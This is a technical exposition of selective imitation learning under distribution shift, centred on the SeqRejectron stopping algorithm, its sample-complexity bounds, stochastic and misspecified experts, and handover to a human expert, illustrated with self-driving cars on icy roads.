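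Dividing the allowance also requires more data to set the thresholds. With n harmless runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that this kind of method can guarantee is 1/(n+1). A limit of 5% for the whole run needs 19 harmless runs, while a limit of 5%/18 for each step needs 359. For a robot with 200 steps, the per-step limit would need 3,999.

With only a few steps, the waste is much smaller. Li studied a two-stage system in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Inputs that were hard at the first stage were often hard at the second too. Directly measuring how often either stage failed gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound when the sample was large enough. The direct limit was worse than the union bound when the sample was too small, because it had to allow for more sampling error.

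### What a per-step guarantee is still good for

A limit on missed alarms can carry over from single states to whole runs without a union bound. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that should sound an alert whenever a human supervisor would. If the system misses at most 5% of the states at which the supervisor would end a run, then at most 5% of dangerous runs pass without a warning, because the system would have to stay silent at every step, including the last. If 20% of all runs become dangerous, at most 1% of all runs become dangerous without a warning. The argument does not apply to false alarms, because a single one at any step can interrupt a safe run.

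Per-step rates are also the right measure when a rejection only pauses the run, for example when a human supplies one action at each rejected state and the policy then continues. With a rejection rate of 1% at each of 200 steps, the human intervenes twice per run on average, whether the rejections are independent or all occur in the same runs. An operator who pays for each intervention needs this average more than the share of runs with at least one intervention.

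The union bound remains useful over short horizons and for systems assembled from separate parts. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) uses it when predicting the positions of moving obstacles, dividing an allowed error probability δ equally over the H steps of a robot's plan. With δ at 5% and a ten-step plan, each prediction may fail 0.5% of the time. Li points out that the stages of a security system may come from different vendors, each supplying only its own error limit. Without further testing, the sum of those limits is the only guarantee available.

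Such limits still depend on the environment. Each stage of Li's system outputs a set of possible answers that should usually include the correct one. When Li calibrated a stage on one collection of network traffic and applied it to another, the sets never included the correct answer in any of the 12 tests, even though the model's single best guess was right in up to 78% of cases.

Some designers may accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings. In tests on robot policies, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found that thresholds set separately at each time step predicted failures earlier than thresholds that limit false alarms over a whole run, but interrupted more of the successful runs.

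## Certifying a whole run: SeqRejectron

SeqRejectron, the main algorithm of Goel and colleagues, runs a policy alongside a small set of other policies and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. It counts the runs that go wrong rather than the steps, so the number of recordings it needs does not grow with run length unless C_max, the bound on a run's total cost, also grows. The simplest version applies when the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic.

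### Rivals that fit every recording

The algorithm starts from two sets of recordings. The m runs from the training environment M include the expert's actions, and the n runs from the test environment N show only the states the expert passed through. For the car, the first set might come from instrumented drives on dry roads, and the second might be dashcam video from icy roads, which shows the road ahead but not the steering angle.

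1. Keep every policy in the class Π that matches the expert's action at every step of all m labelled runs. These policies form the version space. The expert is one of them, because the theory assumes that it belongs to Π.
2. Pick any policy in the version space as the base policy, which will do the driving.
3. For each rival in the version space and each run from N, find the first step at which the rival would act differently from the base policy. This takes no expert actions, since both policies can process the recorded states.
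4. Use these step numbers to choose a small set of rivals, the validators.
5. In deployment, show each new state to the base policy and all the validators. If they all choose the same action, take it. If any validator disagrees, stop before acting.

The rule stops in time if some validator disagrees with the base policy no later than the expert would. Stopping at the step of the base policy's first mistake is early enough, because the rule stops the run before the policy acts. Any policy in the version space could be the expert, so for each one the committee needs a validator that disagrees with the base policy no later than that policy does.

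### Three runs and three rivals

Suppose each run has five steps, we have three recorded runs from N, and the version space contains three rivals besides the base policy. The table gives the first step at which each rival disagrees with the base policy, with 6 meaning "never".

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Rival B | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Rival C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A and B as a committee | 2 | 3 | 4 |

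With A as the only validator, the policy never stops in run 2, even though the base policy makes a mistake at step 3 if the expert is B or C. Adding B fixes this because the committee stops as soon as either member disagrees with the base policy. It stops runs 1, 2 and 3 at steps 2, 3 and 4, and no rival disagrees earlier in any run. A and C would work equally well, but B and C would stop run 1 one step too late if A is the expert, and would never stop run 3.

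The committee also stops some runs unnecessarily. If C is the expert, the base policy handles run 3 perfectly, but A still ends the run at step 4. Such stops in N do not count against the algorithm.

With three rivals, one can try every pair. A realistic class has far too many rivals for that, and it is not obvious that a small committee always exists. Suppose there are 1,000 test runs and 1,000 rivals, and each rival disagrees with the base policy in exactly one run, a different one for each rival. A committee of ten covers only ten runs, but it is late for any given rival on at most one run in 1,000, so it misses almost nothing whichever rival is the expert. More generally, a committee can miss rivals that rarely disagree with the base policy without much harm, and it can easily catch those that disagree often. Goel and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition.

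### Why a small committee is enough

The proof describes a game in which a challenger picks a rival and an opponent picks a committee of K validators. The challenger's score is the share of test runs in which the committee stops strictly after the step where the rival disagrees. Both players may choose at random.

Suppose first that the challenger has to announce its probabilities in advance. The opponent can then draw all K validators from the same distribution, so the challenger's rival and the K validators are K+1 independent draws from it. In any given run, the committee is late only if the rival has a strictly lower step number than every validator.

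The K+1 draws are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them changes no probability, so each draw is equally likely to have the strictly lowest number. At most one draw can have it, so the K+1 equal probabilities add up to at most 1, and each is at most 1/(K+1). This limit holds in every run, so it also holds for the average over runs. A committee of 19 is therefore late in at most 5% of runs on average.

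In practice the learner has to choose first, without knowing which rival is the expert. This does not weaken the guarantee because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who announces its probabilities first can guarantee the same average score as one who announces second, provided the game is finite, one player's gain is the other's loss, and both may randomise. Some distribution over committees of K validators is therefore late in at most 1/(K+1) of test runs, on average, against every rival. This argument does not depend on the number of states, actions, steps or policies.

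When K is 1, randomising the choice of validator helps against the three rivals above. The best fixed validator, A, is late in one run out of three against B or C. Choosing A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3 lowers the average share of late runs to 2/9 against every rival. The general limit for a single validator is 1/2.

A limit on the average still allows an unlucky draw. The algorithm therefore aims for an average late share of at most η/2, where η is the largest acceptable late share. At least half of all draws then have a late share of at most η against the expert. The learner has no way to identify these draws, so it makes k draws and pools their committees. Extra validators can only make the run stop earlier, so the pooled committee fails only if all k draws fail. The probability of that is at most 1 in 2^k, which is below 1% for seven draws.

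### Computing the committee

The minimax theorem shows that a suitable distribution exists but does not produce one. Goel and colleagues compute it by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Give every rival the same weight.
2. Draw K validators at random according to the weights, and add this committee to a list.
3. For each rival, calculate the share of test runs in which the new committee stops too late.
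4. Raise the weights of rivals with high shares, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the learner draws committees at random from the list. In the toy case with K = 1, if the first validator is B, it is late in two runs against A and in one against C, so A gains the most weight and becomes the most likely validator in the next round. If the committees kept missing one rival, its weight would grow until most validators were copies of it, and the committees could no longer miss it.

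The standard update for step 4 is Hedge, which multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the rival's score. The average then exceeds the target by at most ξ, a slack that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. For 1,000 candidate policies, about 270,000 rounds are enough to guarantee a slack of one percentage point with 99% confidence.

Hedge needs a separate weight for every rival, so it is impractical for a large class of neural networks. Goel and colleagues replace the weights with repeated calls to a solver for multiple-instance learning. In multiple-instance learning, items come in bags, and a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. Here a bag holds the states of a run up to some step, and it is positive if the rival disagrees with the base policy on any of them. Goel and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can build or approximate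 such a solver in practice. The number of rounds their bound requires also grows with H², so computing time depends on the horizon even though the data requirement does not. Using a separate selection set for each step would require only standard solvers, but the data requirement would then depend on the horizon. It is an open question whether one of these drawbacks is unavoidable.

### What the theorem promises

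Theorem 1 of Goel and colleagues takes a tolerance η, a slack ξ and a failure probability δ. The number of draws k is log₂(5/δ), rounded up. The pooled committee has at most V = k · ⌈2/η⌉ validators, where the brackets mean rounding up. The other quantity in the theorem measures how many groups of policies the data have to rule out:

Z = (V+1) · log|Π| + log(5/δ).

With probability at least 1−δ, the resulting policy satisfies

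stopping rate in M ≤ Z/m

stopped regret in N ≤ C_max · ( η + 2ξ + √(2(η+2ξ)Z/n) + 3Z/n ).

Both limits apply to whole runs. The first comes from counting groups of one base policy and V validators. Call a group bad if at least one member disagrees with the expert in more than a fraction Z/m of the expert's runs in M. The chance that a given bad group shows no disagreement in m recorded runs is at most e^(−Z). There are at most |Π|^(V+1) groups, so the chance that any bad group goes undetected is at most δ/5. All members of the chosen group come from the version space, so the group showed no disagreement and is very probably not bad. In a run where every member agrees with the expert at every step, the base policy follows the expert and nothing triggers a stop.

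This count is also why the committee has to be small, since each extra validator adds log|Π| to Z. The count does not depend on H because a run counts once whether it has one disagreement or fifty.

In the second limit, η is the share of recorded test runs in which the algorithm tolerates a late stop, and 2ξ allows for imperfect computation. The two terms containing Z/n account for the difference between the n recorded runs and new ones. As in the per-step analysis, C_max limits the extra cost of a run with an undetected mistake.

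A lower η means fewer late stops but more validators, which raises Z. Corollary 1 balances these effects by setting η to √(6k · log|Π| / n), where n is the number of runs from each environment. If 2ξ ≤ η ≤ 1, it guarantees a stopping rate in M of at most 3η/4 and a stopped regret in N of at most 6 · C_max · η.

### Four million runs

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, the required confidence is 95%, C_max is 1, and the stopping rate and the regret should each be at most 5%. Then k is 7 and η is 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. The corollary requires 6 · 7 · log(1,000) / 0.0083² runs from each environment, which is about 4.2 million. The table shows what happens when one of the conditions changes.

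| Change | Runs from each environment |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 million |
| Runs ten times as long, with C_max still 1 | 4.2 million |
| A million candidate policies instead of 1,000 | 8.4 million |
| A target of 2.5% instead of 5% | 17 million |
| C_max of 10 instead of 1 | 420 million |

A rate such as log|Π|/ε² describes the ratios between these rows, which practitioners can use. Halving the target ε quadruples the data required, while longer runs need no extra data if a run's total cost has a fixed limit. The requirement can still depend on the horizon H through C_max or |Π|, as in the bound of Foster and colleagues for behaviour cloning. If every step can cost a full unit, the requirement grows with H².

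The figure of 4.2 million is a poor estimate of how much data a project needs, because it is enough for any two environments and any class of 1,000 policies, and the corollary rounds up several times to simplify the formula. Substituting η = 0.02 directly into Theorem 1, with negligible slack, gives about 97,000 labelled runs and 930,000 state-only runs. That is still a lot of driving, but most of it no longer needs recorded actions.

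Better analysis might improve the constants but cannot improve the dependence on ε in general, because the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues for single predictions also covers runs of one step. That bound leaves open whether far fewer unlabelled examples might be enough when they come from a fixed distribution, because Goldwasser and colleagues ruled that out only for test batches an adversary chose.

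Real policy classes are often easier to handle than the worst case. The theory needs large committees when each validator disagrees with the base policy in only a few test runs, but in a simulated pendulum task a single neural-network validator disagreed in 96% of them. An engineer can also measure the stopping rate in M directly. If the policy completes 59 fresh runs without stopping, the true rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Regret in N is much harder to measure, because recognising an undetected mistake requires the expert's action in that state, which state-only recordings do not contain. The theorem is therefore most valuable for its bound on regret in N.

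### Why not use every rival?

With η at 0.02, the committee may have 700 members, which is large for a class of 1,000 policies. A simpler rule would make every policy in the version space a validator. The expert would then always be on the committee, so the policy would stop before its first mistake. This rule would give zero stopped regret and require no recordings from N.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this rule for single predictions. It proves that the rule never errs and that no other error-free rule can accept more inputs. For a finite class, the rule's rejection rate is at most on the order of |Π|/m. This bound grows linearly with the number of classifiers, while SeqRejectron's grows only logarithmically.

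The same reasoning works for whole runs. The version space could be any of the 2^|Π| subsets of Π, and counting them as before bounds the stopping rate in M by (|Π| · log 2 + log(1/δ))/m. The table compares the two methods for a target of 5%, with η = 0.02, C_max = 1 and 95% confidence.

| Candidate policies | SeqRejectron, labelled runs | SeqRejectron, state-only runs | Every rival, labelled runs |
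|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97,000 | 930,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 million | 190,000 | 1.9 million | 14 million |
| 1 billion | 290,000 | 2.8 million | 14 billion |

For 1,000 candidate policies, using every rival is better in every respect. On these bounds, SeqRejectron needs fewer labelled runs only when there are more than about 9,000 candidates. Neural networks are far beyond that point, since a network with 30 on-off parameters can represent up to a billion policies.

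For infinite classes, the simpler rule can fail completely. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any learner of linear classifiers that must never err has to reject everything. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the lowest rejection rate such learners can guarantee depends on the star number of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which some classifier has a rival at each input, meaning another classifier in the class that differs from it at that input and at none of the others. The star number is infinite for intervals, because a classifier that labels everything 0 has a tiny interval around any point as a rival there. SeqRejectron can ignore most such rivals because each one matters in so few runs. It can handle much larger classes, but it doesn't guarantee perfect safety and has to see runs from N.

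### How often the car stops on ice

The theorem does not limit stops in N. If N is similar enough to M, however, the total variation bound for single predictions carries over to whole runs:

stopping rate in N ≤ Z/m + TV,

where TV is now the distance between the expert's state trajectories in the two environments. The policy can stop only in runs where the base policy or a validator disagrees with the expert. Whether that happens in a given run of the expert depends only on its states, and moving from M to N changes the probability of any such event by at most TV.

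The distance compares whole trajectories, so small changes at each step add up. Suppose ice never occurs in M, but each step on a winter road has an independent 2% chance of showing a patch of it. The distributions of states at any single step might differ by only 2%. But over 200 steps, 98% of runs contain at least one patch, so TV is at least 0.98 and the limit is nearly useless.

Even with a limit near 100%, the car may not stop in every run. If all the validators choose the same action as the base policy on ice, it keeps driving. But suppose the version space contains a policy that brakes on every patch where the base policy steers, like the two drivers who differ only in a skid. Then a committee allowed to stop late in only 2% of recorded runs has to stop the car at or before the first patch in almost all the others. Choosing better validators cannot prevent these stops.

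The algorithm also causes avoidable stops. A single disagreement ends the run, even if 699 of 700 validators agree with the base policy. And the algorithm doesn't favor committees that let the car drive further in N, because it scores them only on whether they stop too late.

An operator can at least estimate the problem before deployment by playing back fresh state-only recordings from N, which shows how often, and how early, the committee would have stopped the expert's car. Goldwasser and colleagues note that held-out data can be used this way to estimate rejection rates in both settings, and the same is true of runs. The deployed policy's stopping rate can exceed the expert's by at most the share of runs with an undetected mistake. If the committee stops most of the recorded runs in the first few seconds, the car will be of little use on ice, even if its guarantee is sound.

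### Recording the expert before deployment

SeqRejectron needs runs of the expert in N before the policy first acts there. Goel and colleagues argue that such data are often easy to find even when the expert's actions are hard to obtain. Public dashcam footage shows how people drive in a new city but not their steering commands. A hospital may have records of patients with sepsis without precise records of the doses they received. In financial markets, prices are public but the best investors' trades are secret.

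These examples are plausible, but the theory also requires the recorded states to contain everything the policy uses as input, so footage from one windscreen camera would not be enough for a car that also relies on radar and wheel sensors. Random dashcam footage also breaks the assumption of a single expert policy, since it shows thousands of drivers with different habits. Goel and colleagues extended the method to different demonstrators and to experts outside Π, but the guarantees weaken as the mismatch grows.

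In some settings, being able to meet the requirement weakens the case for using SeqRejectron. A company that can send its own expert onto icy roads can usually record the steering too, and could then train the car on ice directly. SeqRejectron makes most sense when the expert already works in N and someone else holds the action data, or when privacy rules or cost prevent collecting it.

SeqRejectron's limit on regret does not cover an environment that nobody has recorded. A daily check of uploaded images can wait for the day's batch, but a car has to act as it drives, so the recordings must already exist. If the first ice of the winter arrives before anyone has filmed a drive on it, the validators can still stop the car, but without the limit on regret.

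## Stopping on accumulated disagreement

Stopping at the first disagreement makes sense only if the expert and all candidate policies are deterministic, and many experts are not. A human driver facing the same gap in traffic sometimes pulls out and sometimes waits, so a faithful copy of that driver must choose actions at random with the same probabilities. Goel and colleagues therefore extended SeqRejectron to random policies by letting small disagreements accumulate and stopping when their total exceeds a budget. This version needs far more labelled recordings than the deterministic one.

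### Braking slightly too seldom

Suppose a car is going down an icy hill, and at each step the driver either brakes or coasts. The expert brakes with probability 0.7 and the learned policy with probability 0.6. Whether the two disagree depends on what the rule compares. If it compares actions sampled independently from each policy, they differ at 46% of steps, but two exact copies of the expert would differ at 42%. If it compares the probabilities, it stops the car immediately, even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place. If it compares the most likely actions, it never stops the car, because braking is more likely under both policies.

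Never stopping can lead to many more failures. Suppose the car makes the bend at the bottom only if it brakes on at least 12 of the first 18 steps. The expert makes the bend in 72% of runs and the learned policy in 37%, even though their chances of braking at any one step differ by only 10 percentage points.

### A budget for disagreement

The new rule measures disagreement at each step with the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of action probabilities, p and q:

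d²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the policies have no action in common. For the two drivers it is

1 − √(0.6 · 0.7) − √(0.4 · 0.3) ≈ 0.0055.

For each validator, a rival policy that checks the base policy, the rule keeps a running total of its distance from the base policy. It stops the run as soon as any total exceeds a budget θ. If a validator brakes with probability 0.7 and θ is 0.1, the total is 0.099 after 18 steps and 0.105 at step 19, so the car stops before its nineteenth action. For deterministic policies, every distance is 0 or 1, so any θ between 0 and 1 gives the old rule of stopping at the first disagreement.

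The distance depends on the state but not on the action taken there. The learner can therefore work out when each validator would have stopped a recorded run from N, even though the recordings contain no actions. It then chooses a small committee as before, because the argument for small committees depends only on these stopping times.

The version space has to change as well, since a policy can match every action of a random expert only by luck. The base policy is now the one that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The learner also keeps every policy whose logarithmic loss, averaged over the m labelled runs, is at most γ higher than the base policy's. The smallest γ that the theory allows is (log|Π| + log(8/δ))/m. With 1,000 candidate policies and δ at 5%, this keeps any policy under which the recordings are at most 160,000 times less probable than under the base policy.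 This permitted ratio stays the same however many runs there are, while each new run tends to make the recordings less probable, relative to the base policy, under a policy that differs from the expert in M.

### Why the sum limits the whole run

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next state. Two policies in the same environment share the environment's probabilities, so only their action probabilities can distinguish them. On the hill, the overlap between the policies at one step, Σ√(p·q), is 0.9945. Over 18 steps the overlaps multiply to about 0.905, so the squared distance between the whole runs, which is 1 minus the overlap, is 0.095. The sum of the 18 single-step squared distances is slightly larger, at 0.099. This sum is always an upper limit, because a product of terms 1−x, with each x between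 0 and 1, is never less than 1 minus the sum of the x's.

The distances can vary from state to state, and the overlap between whole runs is an average of such products. In every run, the rule keeps each validator's total at or below θ until the stop, so this average is at least 1−θ. Therefore, the squared distance between the base policy's runs and each validator's runs, cut off at the stop, is at most θ. The argument works in any environment, and the learner does not need to know its dynamics.

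Regret depends on the total variation distance, which is at most √2 times the Hellinger distance. On the hill, this gives an upper bound of 44%, reasonably close to the true value of 35%. Summing the total variation distances of the individual steps would give a bound of 180%.

Another candidate was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) notes that it has an exact rule for combining steps, while Hellinger distance has only weaker properties that are still good enough. But *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) points out that the divergence can be infinite when the Hellinger distance is tiny. This happens if one policy rules out an action that the other takes once in a million runs.

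### Choosing the budget

Theorem 2 of Goel and colleagues limits both the stopping rate in M and the drift from the expert in N. Let η be the tolerated share of late stops, as before, and let K = ⌈log₂(4/δ)⌉ · ⌈2/η⌉ be the largest possible size of the committee. The theorem requires

m ≥ (log|Π| + log(8/δ)) / γ labelled runs and

n ≥ 8 · ((K+1) · log|Π| + log(4/δ)) / η state-only runs.

With probability at least 1−δ, the stopping rate then satisfies

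stopping rate in M ≤ 12Kγ · (1 + 1/θ),

and the total variation distance between the policy's and the expert's runs in N, up to the stop, is at most √(2θ) + 2η. Costs before the stop lie between 0 and C_max, so

stopped regret in N ≤ C_max · (√(2θ) + 2η).

The first limit holds because every policy in the version space fits the recordings nearly as well as the base policy does, so it must behave much like the base policy in M. A validator that often exceeded the budget in M would differ too much from the base policy to be in the version space.

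Suppose there are 1,000 candidate policies, C_max is 1, δ is 5%, and both limits should be 5%. Setting η to 0.0083 and θ to 0.00056 achieves this with about 8.7 billion labelled runs and 11 million state-only runs. The table shows the effect of changing only the budget.

| Budget θ | Limit on stopping rate in M | Limit on stopped regret in N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00014 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 0.00056 | 5% | 5% |
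| 0.0022 | 1.25% | 8.3% |

Quadrupling θ cuts the limit on stops to about a quarter but doubles the part of the regret limit that comes from drift. The middle budget is also so strict that a validator that brakes with probability 0.7 exceeds it at the first step if the base policy brakes with probability 0.6. For a validator to stay under this budget for 200 steps, its probabilities have to be within about 0.2 percentage points of the base policy's if both are near one half.

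For a deterministic expert, the same target took 97,000 labelled runs, so randomness raises the requirement about 90,000 times. The constants are loose in both cases, but the growth rates differ too. According to Corollary 2, a suitable choice of θ, γ and η brings both the stopping rate in M and the stopped regret divided by C_max down to the order of

(L_δ/m)^(1/4) + (L_δ/n)^(1/2),

where L_δ = ⌈log₂(4/δ)⌉ · (log|Π| + log(8/δ)). Halving both targets takes 16 times as many labelled runs and four times as many state-only runs.

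The fourth power comes from drift being proportional to the square root of θ. To keep regret below ε, θ has to be about ε² and η about ε. The limit on stops is then about γ/ε³, and keeping that below ε requires γ to be about ε⁴. As with deterministic policies, the horizon matters only if it raises C_max or |Π|. If every step can add a full unit to C_max, the number of labelled runs this bound requires grows with the fourth power of the run length.

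### At least a cubic number of examples

Part of this data requirement is unavoidable, at least for learners that must take their base policy from the class Π, as SeqRejectron and Rejectron do. Goel and colleagues prove that such learners can need on the order of log|Π|/ε³ labelled examples even when a run has only one step.

Their construction extends the rare-number construction that Goldwasser and colleagues used for single predictions. Suppose M contains 100 equally common road situations, and only ten occur in N. In each of these ten, the expert brakes with probability either 0.7 or 0.3, and the learner does not know which. In the other 90, the expert brakes half the time. The action the expert takes less often has a loss of 1, and the other has a loss of 0.

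If the stopping rate in M is capped at 5%, the learner can reject only five of the ten situations. If it guesses on the other five, it is wrong half the time, and each wrong guess raises the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.7. The average regret in N is then 0.1, twice the permitted 0.05. The learner therefore has to find out from the recordings which option the expert favors.

If the target is halved to 2.5%, the construction uses 200 situations in M, so each of the ten situations in N appears half as often in the recordings. The expert's probabilities also move to 0.6 and 0.4, which take about four times as many observations to tell apart. Together, these changes multiply the number of examples by eight, which is the cubic growth in the bound. The factor log|Π| comes from the number of situations in N, because ten situations with two possibilities each make 2^10 policies.

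The lower bound assumes that the learner must choose a policy from the class, so it does not show that every method needs a cubic number of examples. A learner without this restriction could repeat, in each of the ten situations, an action it once saw the expert take there. Its expected cost, averaged over the possible recordings, would equal the expert's.

| Expert | Labelled runs, same dynamics | Labelled runs, changed dynamics |
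|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Random | 1/ε² | between 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴ |

The table shows how requirements grow for a fixed class and fixed C_max. The column for unchanged dynamics comes from Foster and colleagues, who proved that the faster rate for cloning a deterministic expert cannot be achieved in general when the expert is random. In the bottom right cell, the lower figure applies to learners restricted to the class. It is not known whether the true rate there is 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴.

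Nobody has found an efficient exact method for computing the committee when the class is large. For the summed distances, Goel and colleagues know of no counterpart to the multiple-instance reduction, and they leave guarantees for practical approximations to future work.

### When no candidate matches the expert

All these results assume that the expert's policy is in Π. This assumption often fails in practice, for example when a human driver hears a siren that the car's sensors do not pick up. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible because neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove it.

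Extra data can make the original version of SeqRejectron worse. Suppose the best policy in Π departs from the expert in 1% of runs. It has about a 0.004% chance of matching the expert in all of 1,000 recorded runs, so the exact version space probably excludes it and may well be empty.

Goel and colleagues solve this, for deterministic experts and policies, by penalising disagreement on the training data instead of forbidding it. They first measure how well the class can do. For a policy π, let d_M(π) be the probability that a run of the expert in M contains at least one state where π would act differently, and let d_N(π) be the same probability in N. Then

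Δ = min over π in Π of max(d_M(π), d_N(π)).

A small Δ means that a single policy in the class copies the expert from start to finish in nearly every run in both environments. This standard is demanding for long runs, because departing from the expert at one step out of 200 counts as much as departing at all 200.

The base policy is now the one that departs from the expert in the fewest training runs, and any policy in Π can be a rival or a validator. The challenger in the committee game still scores the share of test runs in which the committee stops too late. It now also loses Λ times the share of training runs in which its rival contradicts the expert, and gains Λ times the average of that share over the validators. If both players draw from the same distribution, these two terms cancel on average, so the old limit of 1/(K+1) still holds, where K is now the size of a single committee.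 The resulting committees protect best against rivals that fit the training data well. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt Rejectron in a similar way, by giving each training example less weight than in the exact version, which uses n+1 copies of it.

With unlimited data, Theorem 3 gives these limits, averaged over the random choice of committee:

stopping rate in M ≤ 4(K+1)Δ + 2/Λ

stopped regret in N ≤ C_max · ((1 + 4Λ)Δ + 2/K).

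A larger committee misses fewer mistakes but includes more validators that wrongly contradict the expert. Similarly, a larger Λ keeps poor validators out, but it also weakens protection against rivals that fit the training data imperfectly, and the best available stand-in for the expert may be one of them. Setting K and Λ to about 1/√Δ balances these effects. With finite data, Corollary 4 puts the stopping rate and the regret divided by C_max at the order of

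√Δ + √(L/m) + √(L/n),

where L = log(3|Π|/δ). More recordings shrink the last two terms but leave √Δ unchanged.

Because of the square root, even a small mismatch raises the limits sharply. If Δ is 1%, the best choice of K and Λ gives limits of about 60%, even with unlimited data and C_max at 1. Limits of 5% require Δ to be below about one run in 13,000. A neural network that imitates human drivers over long trips is unlikely to reach that, so in such cases the theorem is more informative about how errors scale than about how safe the car is.

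Better analysis could improve the constants, but probably not the square root. The lower bound for single predictions is also a square root, √(η/8), where η is the error rate of the best classifier. Klivans and colleagues also obtain a rejection rate of order r and an error rate of order λ/r for single predictions, where λ measures how poorly one classifier can fit both the training and the test labels. The learner can choose r freely, and setting r = √λ makes both rates of order √λ.

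This version's guarantee also holds only on average over draws of the committee, so a particular committee can do worse. The original algorithm pools several committees to guard against an unlucky draw, but here each extra committee would add to the mismatch.

### Different drivers in M and N

The same method works if one demonstrator supplies the runs from M and another supplies the runs from N. For example, a company might record its own test driver on dry roads and use someone else's footage of driving on ice. Goel and colleagues replace Δ with Δ_off, which compares each policy with the first demonstrator in M and with the second in N. The error is then of order √Δ_off plus the same sampling terms.

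The two drivers can disagree in some places. Δ_off is small if one policy in the class can behave like the first driver on dry roads and like the second on ice, which is possible if the state reveals which road the car is on. But if both environments include the same stretch of ordinary road, and one driver overtakes there while the other stays in lane, no deterministic policy can match both. Δ_off may then be close to one half or higher, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Regret is now measured against the second driver.

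Goel and colleagues suggest applying this extension to dashcam footage from many drivers, but their theorem still assumes that all the footage from N comes from a single deterministic policy, so it does not cover this case.

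## Handing control to an expert instead of stopping

Stopped regret does not count anything that happens after a stop, so a rule can score perfectly and still do harm. Suppose an expert crashes in 1% of runs on an icy motorway, and each crash counts as a loss of 1. A learned policy halts in its lane at the first patch of ice in every run, and other vehicles hit 5% of the halted cars. Its stopped regret is zero, because neither driver has incurred any loss by the time of the stop, yet it has five times as many crashes as the expert. Goel and colleagues describe a car in a blizzard that "safely pulls over", but pulling over requires steering and braking on ice, which their definition of a stop does not include.

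### The switched policy

An alternative to stopping is to let the expert finish the run. The switched policy follows the learned policy until the stopping rule triggers, then follows the expert from that step onward. Switched regret is the switched policy's expected cost over the whole run in N, minus the expected cost when the expert acts throughout.

If a human driver takes over at the first patch of ice and crashes in the usual 1% of runs, switched regret is zero. If the learned policy approached the ice too fast, causing the driver to crash in 4% of runs, switched regret is 0.03, while stopped regret is still zero. Switched regret therefore includes harm that occurs after the handover because of the policy's earlier actions.

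SeqRejectron's limit on stopped regret also holds for switched regret when policies are deterministic. If the rule stops the policy no later than its first mistake, the car is where the expert would have taken it, and the expert drives the rest of the run. Otherwise the costs differ by at most C_max, as before. The earlier limit also carries over for random policies, because letting the expert finish both runs adds no new difference between them.

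### Why low expert variance helps

For random policies, Goel and colleagues also prove a better rate, which depends on how much the expert's random choices matter. Suppose that at one point in a run the expert brakes with probability 0.7, after which the expected remaining cost is 0.1, and otherwise coasts, after which it is 0.2. The average is 0.13, so braking is 0.03 better than average and coasting 0.07 worse. The expert variance σ² is the expected square of this deviation, summed over all steps. This one decision contributes

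0.7 · 0.03² + 0.3 · 0.07² = 0.0021.

The variance is zero if every action the expert might take leads to the same expected cost, and it is never more than C_max². Let v = σ²/C_max², which lies between 0 and 1. Corollary 3 says that, with suitable parameters and probability at least 1−δ, the stopping rate in M and the switched regret divided by C_max are both at most of order

(v · L_δ/m)^(1/4) + (L_δ · log(em)/m)^(1/3) + (L_δ/n)^(1/2),

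where m, n and L_δ are as in Corollary 2.

A policy that brakes slightly too seldom does little damage if coasting is nearly as good. When v is close to zero, the loss from drifting from the expert is roughly proportional to the disagreement budget θ instead of its square root. The budget can then be about ε instead of ε², and the number of labelled runs needed grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁴. With ε at 5% and v at 0.0021, the policy needs about a twentieth as many labelled runs as with v = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

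The cubic lower bound for learners restricted to the policy class also applies to switched regret, because its construction uses single-step runs. But the expert's variance in that construction is about 1/4, so the bound does not show how much data a learner needs when the expert has low variance.

It is unknown whether stopped regret has a similar bound. One obstacle is that a run can stop after a choice but before its consequences. Suppose the expert either brakes, at an immediate cost of 0.5, or coasts, at a cost of 0.5 ten steps later. Both choices have the same total cost over the full run, so the variance is zero. But if the rule stops the run before the ten steps are up, only braking has incurred its cost, so a policy that brakes too often has positive stopped regret.

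### When the handover comes too late

The theory assumes an expert who can take over at any time without penalty. A human driver who has been reading may need three seconds to do so. At ten decisions a second and 90 km/h, that is 30 steps and 75 metres. During that time, the learned policy keeps driving through states the rule has rejected. If each step had an independent 1% chance of starting an unrecoverable slide, the driver would take over too late in 26% of cases. An earlier warning would help, but a stopping rule cannot react to ice that is still out of sight. Even an instant handover can come too late. In one video game that Goel and colleagues tested, it did worse than never handing over.

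The model also treats the expert as a policy that needs only the current state, but a person may need to know what happened in the previous minute. Switched regret does not penalize asking for help, so a learned policy could hand over control in every run in N, which could overwhelm the people who answer the calls.

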